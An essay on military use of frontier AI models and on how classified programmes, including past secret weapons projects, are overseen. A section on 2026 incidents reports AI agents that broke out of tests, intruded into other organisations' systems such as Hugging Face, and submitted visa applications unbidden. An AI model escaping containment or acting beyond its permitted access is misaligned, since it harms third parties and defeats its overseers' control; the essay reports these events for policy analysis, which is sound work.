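Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon switched to companies with different terms. The refusal caused the military about seven months of disruption, though not immediately, since the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed. A refusal would disrupt a customer more if one company were far ahead of the others, or if all the leading companies refused the same uses. When several suppliers offer models of similar quality, a single company can decide what its own model does but has little influence over what the armed forces do.

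A company with other customers can refuse the Pentagon, but a contractor that sold only to the Pentagon would have to give way or close. Anthropic says the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest sum any company had raised in a flotation, according to Adevărul.

OpenAI argues that a supplier can sell to the military and still keep its limits on use. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, controls the software that screens requests, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These safeguards are stronger than a written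 usage policy alone, because OpenAI can detect and block at least some misuse.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than its list. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The contract forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they later change, and that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. The second argument is reasonable for a missile that must work without a radio link, but less so for a drone that has one.

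Public criticism led OpenAI and the department to tighten the terms on 2 March. The added language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which intercepts communications, would need a new agreement. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so readers had to trust the company's description of the rest. The oversight section is blacked out in the papers released since, so readers still have to trust the company's description of it.

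Checking compliance on a secret network is hard even for the supplier. A source told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), that "the whole game" was to build systems to oversee how the models are used. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. Anthropic's experience supports their concern. According to Biddle, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

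The September ruling makes such oversight legally risky too. The court treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as part of the danger, and OpenAI advertises a very similar ability as its main safeguard. The Pentagon shows no sign that it wants to blacklist OpenAI, and Michael said in May that "guardrails are something that are negotiable". But a supplier that now blocked a use the department considered authorised would risk the same label. Unless the full court changes the ruling, an American supplier's limits on military use last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

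### China's use of commercial and open-weight models

The publisher of an open-weight model has even less control, because it has no cloud service to switch off. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, from Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released in 2023. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could only object.

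The evidence for ChatBIT is good because its developers described it in their own paper, but it shows an experiment rather than a tool in service. The model was also small and well behind the frontier when the paper appeared.

Procurement records show wider use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were prominent among the winners, but so were universities and newer companies without obvious state ownership. The contracts cover all kinds of AI, and many do not involve language models.

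In October 2025, Reuters looked at language models in particular and found a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. One tender mentioned Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, had also shown an autonomous military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A tender proves only that an office wanted something, not that the office received it or that it worked, and an arms maker's promotional claims are even weaker evidence.

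In June 2025, an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. Reuters could not verify the count. Such mentions don't by themselves show that DeepSeek helped the military, because a military office can download the company's models without having any dealings with it.

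This evidence suggests that China's armed forces adapt civilian models much as the Pentagon does, though they make more use of models that anyone can download. But Chinese offices publish only their less sensitive purchases, and no court will order them to release the rest.

### Israel's intelligence model

The best-known case of a military unit building its own language model is that of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the unit was training a model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. Commercial models handled formal written Arabic much better than the spoken dialects used in phone calls and messages.

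The reporting relied mainly on unnamed security sources, but an important part came from Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, who had described the project at a public conference and said it needed "psychotic amounts" of data. Reservists from large technology companies helped build the model after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

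In April 2025 the New York Times described what appears to be related work, in which analysts used a chatbot built on an Arabic-language model to gauge public reactions in the Arab world. The chatbot had trouble with slang and made some obvious errors.

Unit 8200 seems to have done what the Pentagon was still planning a year later, in that it trained a language model on secret intelligence. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the result was a frontier model. To see how large the gap is likely to be, take a model with 70 billion parameters. Training uses roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, such a model would have to learn from

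10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 trillion tokens.

That is more text than most public models of that size have used, and it would take thousands of advanced chips running for months. A unit that wants to search intercepted phone calls does not need anything so large. Its model is an example of the specialised military AI that compute thresholds miss.

### Proposals for a state-run project

Several American groups have urged the government to do more than buy AI from companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so even under this plan private companies would do much of the work.

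*America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run the US consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what a national project to build superhuman AI would need, concentrating on security. The company's better-known 2024 report for the State Department was mostly about regulating private developers. The Harrises argued that existing data centres could not keep a model safe from Chinese spies, and that a cheap attack on the right equipment could put a very expensive site out of action for months. They thought a government would have to plan new sites with security in mind from the start, which takes years, because it could not adequately secure today's laboratories by taking them over.

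In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. They expected China to see such a project as an attempt at domination and to respond with sabotage or worse. They also doubted that a project of that size could stay hidden.

The closest existing thing to a state project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to work with private partners and use its national laboratories' supercomputers to train AI models for science. Some of those laboratories also design nuclear weapons. But the mission is public and focuses on scientific research, and announcing it did not give the laboratories a model as good as the companies' best.

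### Has any armed force trained a frontier model from scratch?

There is no public evidence that any armed force has built its own frontier model. The closest cases are Unit 8200's Arabic model, which was specialised, and ChatBIT, which was built on another developer's model. The models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon came from other companies.

Military AI spending is hard to follow, so a lack of evidence means less than it otherwise would. The Pentagon favours deals called other transaction agreements for its AI work, including the 2025 contracts. These agreements fall outside the normal procurement rules, and agencies do not have to list them on the government's public spending website. The main alternative was another federal database, but according to Poulson, who investigates military technology contracts, the Trump administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to it.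 The Intercept had to sue to see contracts that the Pentagon had announced in a press release, and unannounced contracts would be even harder to find.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much silence should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a given state has a secret frontier programme, and a 60 percent chance that a real programme would have leaked by now. Finding no leak should lower the estimate to

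(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2 percent.

If the state is so closed that a programme would have had just a 20 percent chance of leaking, the estimate falls only to about 4 percent. These inputs are invented, and reasonable people would choose others. But a lack of leaks from Washington should lower the estimate more than a lack of leaks from Beijing, and neither should lower it to zero.

The Pentagon's response to losing its supplier suggests that it had no comparable model of its own, and is better evidence of this than silence about such a model. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department spent months moving its most sensitive work to other companies' products. If it had owned a comparable model, it would probably have used it then. An intelligence agency might conceivably have held one back to protect the secret, but a frontier model that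 goes unused while the armed forces are at war and short of a supplier gives them little advantage.

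## Who oversees classified programmes inside a state?

In the United States, Congress is the most powerful outside check on classified programmes because it approves their budgets. Its armed services and intelligence committees also question officials about the work. Inspectors general, whistleblowers and the courts are weaker checks. Nearly all of this oversight relies on a few people with access to secret information that they are not allowed to disclose.

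### Congress and the budget

The US government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated. The public defence budget covers ordinary programmes, and the committees that oversee secret programmes receive details of them in a classified annex. Those committees can refuse to fund a programme, reduce its funding or attach conditions.

Overseers would almost certainly notice a very large AI project. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, according to published government totals, so a project on the scale of Apollo would nearly double that budget. A $1 billion training run would be much easier to miss, especially if the classified budget annex listed it as general computing.

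Parts of a programme can survive even after Congress cuts off its funding. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of records. The same law let some of the project's tools continue under the classified budget for foreign intelligence. In 2006, when most voters had reason to think the project was over, journalists reported that parts of it had moved to the NSA.

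An administration can also ignore Congress. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that Congress can enforce its instructions to the Pentagon only through appropriations, oversight and impeachment. It says the administration has refused to follow some directions in recent defence law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The new committee chairs will also be able to ask about secret programmes, though the public may never hear the answers.

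### Special access programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme with extra restrictions: even someone with a top secret clearance needs separate permission to see it. The Pentagon must report on these programmes and their costs to the defence committees every year. Before it starts a new one, it must notify the committees and wait 30 days.

The Pentagon acknowledges some special access programmes and conceals the existence of others. For the most restricted, known as waived programmes, the defence secretary can omit information from the annual report to Congress if including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give that information to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, usually about eight people in total.

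The "Gang of Eight" consists of the party leaders in both chambers of Congress and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The president can notify only these eight of the most sensitive covert actions. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. Training a model would not normally count, so an intelligence agency that trained one would have to keep the full intelligence committees informed.

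Members who receive such a restricted briefing may not understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after learning about a secret surveillance programme. He said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme because he was unable to consult his staff. The programme continued. A senator told about a secret AI model would be in much the same position, but the subject would be technically harder.

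### Inspectors general, whistleblowers and courts

An inspector general audits a department from the inside. The Pentagon's inspector general has cleared staff who can examine special access programmes, but the office can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can halt an investigation into intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

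In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The division promotes the safe and ethical use of AI. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage, but its officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to The Vanguard USA. If the Pentagon has so few staff for its public work on AI safety, its classified programmes may receive little internal scrutiny.

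Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. If the inspector general finds it credible, the complaint should reach the intelligence committees within about three weeks. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks and released it only under heavy political pressure.

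The legal definition of an urgent concern covers serious problems and breaches of law, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A researcher's report that managers had falsified a safety test would clearly qualify, but a warning that the model was too dangerous to build might not, because the agency could call it a disagreement about policy. An employee who went to a newspaper instead could go to prison.

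Courts can hear cases about secret work, but the government can ask them to exclude evidence under the state secrets privilege. In the 1990s, former workers at Area 51, a secret air force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste. The suit led environmental officials to inspect the site, but the workers never saw the results. President Clinton then exempted the site from having to disclose classified information under the hazardous waste law, and an appeals court dismissed the workers' claims in 1998.

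Freedom of information requests are an even weaker check. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified documents, and judges seldom overrule them. Requests work best for unclassified paperwork around a programme, such as the AI contracts that The Intercept obtained.

### The Manhattan Project and Chevaline

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and for most of the war almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. The army paid for it from general funds, including a budget item called "Expediting Production", until the sums became too large. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb. In June they told four senators. These leaders got their colleagues to approve the money without a debate.

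As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. The committee came across the Manhattan Project in 1943, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. Truman received a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years.

The congressional leaders could have refused to fund the Manhattan Project, but they had no scientists of their own to tell them whether it was safe or likely to work. Defenders of narrow oversight can fairly reply that the project succeeded. It was also unusually easy to hide, since it cost less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. A project that took the same share of national income would be much more conspicuous in a peacetime budget.

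Britain hid a nuclear programme, Chevaline, in peacetime. It was an upgrade to the country's Polaris submarine missiles, designed to get their warheads past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government began it in the early 1970s, and the Labour governments that followed continued it without telling Parliament or most of their own ministers. Labour had said in 1974 that it would not move towards a new generation of nuclear weapons, so its leaders had political as well as military reasons for secrecy.

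Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, revealed Chevaline to the House of Commons on 24 January 1980 and put the cost at about £1 billion. The 1972 estimate had been £175 million, or about £540 million in 1980 prices, since British prices had roughly tripled. The real cost had therefore almost doubled. Weapons projects that aren't secret often overrun by as much, so secrecy may not have caused the increase, but it prevented MPs from asking about it while they could still cancel the project.

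Parliament unknowingly approved money for Chevaline each year because the Ministry of Defence funded the programme from its general budget. After the Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised it in 1982, the ministry began giving MPs regular statements on its largest projects. This improved later oversight, but Chevaline was already entering service.

### Rocky Flats and the nuclear safety board

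American nuclear weapons plants had too little safety oversight. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required civilian reactors to have licences, while the Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons plants under its own rules. In 1974 Congress gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission but left the weapons plants with the agency that soon became the Department of Energy. The department therefore both ran the plants and judged their safety.

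Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. It was an exempt programme rather than a covert one, because local people knew the plant was there, though they did not know how much plutonium it released. A fire in 1957 spread contamination beyond the site, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the soil. After a second large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The clean-up ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

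A licensing authority could have stopped production until the contractor fixed the plant. The Department of Energy had to meet targets for new warheads, which gave it a strong reason to keep the plant running. It even argued that hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court in Tennessee ruled otherwise in 1984. Licensing would not have guaranteed safety, since civilian regulation was also weak in the 1950s and a licensed reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

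Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, the year before the raid. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its staff hold clearances, work inside the plants and can demand documents. When the board finds a serious problem, it sends the energy secretary a recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. Recommendations about an imminent or severe threat also go to the president. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

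The Department of Energy has accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations, at least in part. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other dangerous materials were sitting in unsafe tanks and containers, where workers had left them when weapons production stopped. The department agreed to make the materials safe, which took more than a decade. The board's recommendations are influential partly because Congress and local communities can read most of them, and a secretary who rejects one has to explain why.

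The board and the department have repeatedly clashed over access. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited which facilities and documents the board could see. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in 2019 and the department rewrote the order, which suggests that an advisory body needs a legislature willing to defend it.

### Would a similar board suit classified AI?

A board for classified AI could copy several features of the nuclear board, including security-cleared staff, permanent access and a requirement that the responsible minister reply. It could examine secret models without publishing their details. Because the board would only advise, a defence ministry would have less reason to oppose it than to oppose a licensing authority.

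The nuclear board oversees plants, but the law that created it excludes the safety of the weapons themselves. In AI, the model itself can be the hazard, so a board that checked only the data centre's locks and power supply would miss most of the danger. An AI board would need access to the model, the records of its behaviour and the instructions that officers give it.

The board would also have less settled science to draw on. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a container can safely hold, but there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, according to computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Kapoor adds that testers need to look at every step an agent takes, since an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the correct result. A cleared board would therefore need full logs, which are among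 the most sensitive records a military AI system produces.

Speed is another difficulty. The nuclear board could wait ten years for a department to repackage plutonium because plutonium changes slowly. A military may replace its language model several times in that period. An AI board would therefore probably need at least one power that the nuclear board lacks, the power to suspend a model's use briefly while it investigates. Defence ministries would resist this, especially in wartime, and a legislature could reasonably let the president override a suspension as long as the intelligence committees were told.

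In November 2026, House Republicans proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, a more modest measure that would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no power to regulate, and that its findings could not make anyone legally liable. The board would sit inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so it would be less independent than the nuclear board. It would also start work only after an incident.

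### The unpublished testing framework of 2026

The White House has applied secrecy to the oversight of commercial models. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House and AI companies working together on "secret safety measures". These appear to be the framework for testing frontier models that President Trump ordered in June, which lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

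The White House decided not to publish the framework and to share it only with the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities but neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. The White House announced no agreements after it met the companies in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the White House nor the companies have to publish test results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to reveal that the company had submitted its Astra model.

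Five Democratic senators complained on 3 August that the administration's way of restricting access to models was "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a public framework in law. They argued that customers who feared losing access to American models without warning might switch to Chinese ones (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the White House's AI framework, which was still secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

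Some critics of regulation were also unhappy with the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for tests they know little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other critics fear the government could quietly give the chosen companies a head start.

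There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. An opinion column, Semafor's *View*, argues that the tests give the government early warning of new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private. Publishing the exact test questions could also let developers train their models to pass. But neither reason justifies hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review takes or who else receives early access, so the government could publish those rules and classify the tests.

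Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the freedom of information law for documents about the US government's AI testing framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages in September, which revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the organisation. A request for records about a classified military model would probably produce even less.

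### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026 several companies' AI agents broke out of tests and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. Meta disclosed a break-in by its own AI in August.

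In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

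Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House told AI companies they must report and fix security incidents. It did not say how it would enforce this or punish companies that failed to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The rule as described applies to companies, so it may not cover government laboratories.

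Suppose a classified military agent did something similar. The contractor could tell its military customer, but secrecy law would normally stop it from telling the public. Outside researchers could not examine the model or its logs. If the agent reached the open internet, a victim could still notice the attack and announce it, as Hugging Face did. But it might never learn that an American agency was responsible, and might well blame a foreign government. If the agent stayed on a closed network, any victims would be government offices, which would also have to keep the incident secret.

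Congress might learn more about an incident in a classified military programme than about one at a commercial company. In August House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Reuters, *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). The companies had no legal duty to reply. A committee that oversees a military programme can demand the programme's logs in a closed session and threaten its budget. Closed sessions already take place for commercial models, as in April, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House homeland security staff in separate classified meetings, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). But an oversight committee would first have to know that an incident had happened, and the officials who could report it would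 often be the ones at fault.

A bipartisan Senate bill from October would make the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, which could give the Pentagon better information about the models it buys (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The White House task force is also working on national standards for reporting incidents. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, is a Pentagon official and would be helping to write rules for the Pentagon's own suppliers.

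### Government testers with clearances

Government AI institutes could test classified models without making them public. The American institute, a small centre in the Commerce Department, recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

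It is feasible for people with security clearances to test AI models in classified settings. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear arsenal, tested Claude in a top secret environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Testers could ask questions that would have been illegal to send to an ordinary chatbot. But they were examining a company's product with the company's consent. CAISI's agreements are also with companies, and give it no right to test a model that the military has trained or modified for itself. Even if the military invited CAISI to test such a model, CAISI could not block its use.

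The centre is also losing some of its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Supporters say the closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

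CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The nuclear safety board receives roughly $40 million a year to oversee a few sites whose dangers scientists have studied for 80 years.

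## How did earlier secret weapons programmes escape inspectors?

Governments have usually hidden weapons programmes from inspectors by working at sites the inspectors did not visit, though in one major case there were no inspectors. Foreign intelligence services often suspected the work years before anyone could prove it, but they were bad at judging how far it had progressed. No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so the history of nuclear and biological weapons is the best evidence of how long a state can hide a large technical project from its rivals.

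The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The other members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it, under rules called safeguards. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the explosive material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share to about 90 percent. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so a state can have an innocent reason to own them.

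### Five countries compared

| Programme | Secret work began | First strong outside suspicion | Public confirmation | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | End of 1971 | 1979 | 1992 | 20 | A defector, then an official admission |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | 1981 | Early 1980s | 1991 | 10 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
| Iran's early enrichment work | Mid-1980s | 1992 | 2003 | About 18 | An exile group, then inspections |
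| Iran's site near Qom | 2007 or earlier | Before September 2009 | 2009 | At least 2 | Foreign intelligence |
| Libya's purchases from A. Q. Khan | 1995 | About 2000 | 2003 | 8 | Agents inside the network and a seized shipment |
| South Africa's bomb | 1974 | 1977 | 1993 | 19 | Satellite images, then voluntary disclosure |

The years hidden run from the start of the secret work to public confirmation, and some starting dates are approximate. Outsiders strongly suspected all five countries within about eight years, but proof usually took another decade or more. No country's secret work was first discovered through routine inspections.

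### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Britain's original draft provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them when settling the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

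A few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme broke the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975. It included 40 to 50 facilities, some under the defence, agriculture and health ministries and others under Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. Several plants could produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

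The civilian cover was believable because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as bioweapons plants. Many staff also knew only part of what was going on. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, told interviewers that for a long time he had not realised his work violated the treaty, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001).

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States alleged that the bacteria had come from a military laboratory. The Americans were right, but they could not get into the laboratory to prove it.

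After Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, the British and American governments knew a great deal about the programme, but at first this did little to help them end it. Their leaders and senior officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers prove that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme while he was denying it to them, though Leitenberg adds that Gorbachev's own military officials habitually lied to him too.

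President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites, but negotiators never settled the terms and the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to the former Biopreparat plants and confirmed that they had turned to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

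After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. They stopped in 1971, before the convention was signed. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded in his 2014 testimony that the campaign had not affected the Soviet decision to break the convention. Either way, the convention gave the United States no procedure for proving that its programme had ended.

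### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq was an NPT member, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France was building for Iraq. American analysts thought the reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons, but according to later research, the French had designed and staffed it to make this difficult (cited in Burr, 2013, *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*). After the raid Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret.

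Hansen (2011) recounts in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that US intelligence believed Iraq had a secret nuclear programme, but years of IAEA inspections found nothing significant. The inspectors were checking whether any declared material had gone missing. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while undeclared work went on in other buildings at the same site.

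On the second day of the 1991 Gulf War, American defence officials claimed that air strikes had crippled a small Iraqi nuclear programme. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found a programme much larger than anyone had expected, which could probably have produced a weapon in two or three more years. By 1996 the IAEA believed it had eliminated the programme's equipment and buildings.

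The IAEA already had a legal power to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it first used this power against an unwilling government in 1993, in North Korea. Its inspectors had analysed samples of nuclear waste and concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than the 90 grams it admitted to. They asked to see two suspected waste stores, and North Korea refused. The safeguards system had exposed a false declaration at a declared site, but the agency could only refer the refusal to the Security Council.

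### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran, also an NPT member, hid sensitive nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly two decades. CIA director Robert Gates told Congress in 1992 that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons and might have them by 2000. The United States persuaded Argentina and China not to sell Iran sensitive equipment, but did not learn until 2000 that Iran was increasingly buying from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran a black market in centrifuges.

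By 2001 American intelligence was watching suspicious construction at Natanz, in central Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant there and a heavy-water facility at Arak. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in 2003, and Iran then had to account for many years of unreported work.

Building the Natanz plant in secret was probably lawful. Under its arrangements with the IAEA at the time, Iran had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The IAEA had asked its members in 1992 to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran did not accept this rule until 2003, and in 2007 it announced that it would go back to the old one. Iran did break its safeguards agreement by failing to report nuclear material and experiments.

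Iran built its next secret plant inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009, after realising that foreign intelligence services had found the site, Iran sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about it. The American, British and French leaders then made their intelligence public, and inspectors visited the plant soon afterwards. Iran said it had begun the project in 2007, though Western officials suspected an earlier start. By then several governments were watching Iran closely, which probably explains why this plant stayed hidden for much less time than the earlier work.

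### Libya buys a programme

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to acquire a bomb. In a declassified report published by Burr, the CIA blamed the programme's failings on "poor leadership" and a lack of planning, and thought Libya "highly unlikely" to succeed within ten years. That was a fair judgment of what Libya could build on its own.

In 1995 Libya asked Khan to sell it everything it needed to develop and build nuclear weapons. His network delivered 20 centrifuges and parts for more in 1997, made a final deal in 2000, and later supplied a bomb design. Because much of the industrial work took place abroad, at facilities in Malaysia and elsewhere, spies who watched only Libya could easily miss it. Israel's intelligence services missed it, according to Bowen, Dover and Goodman in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*.

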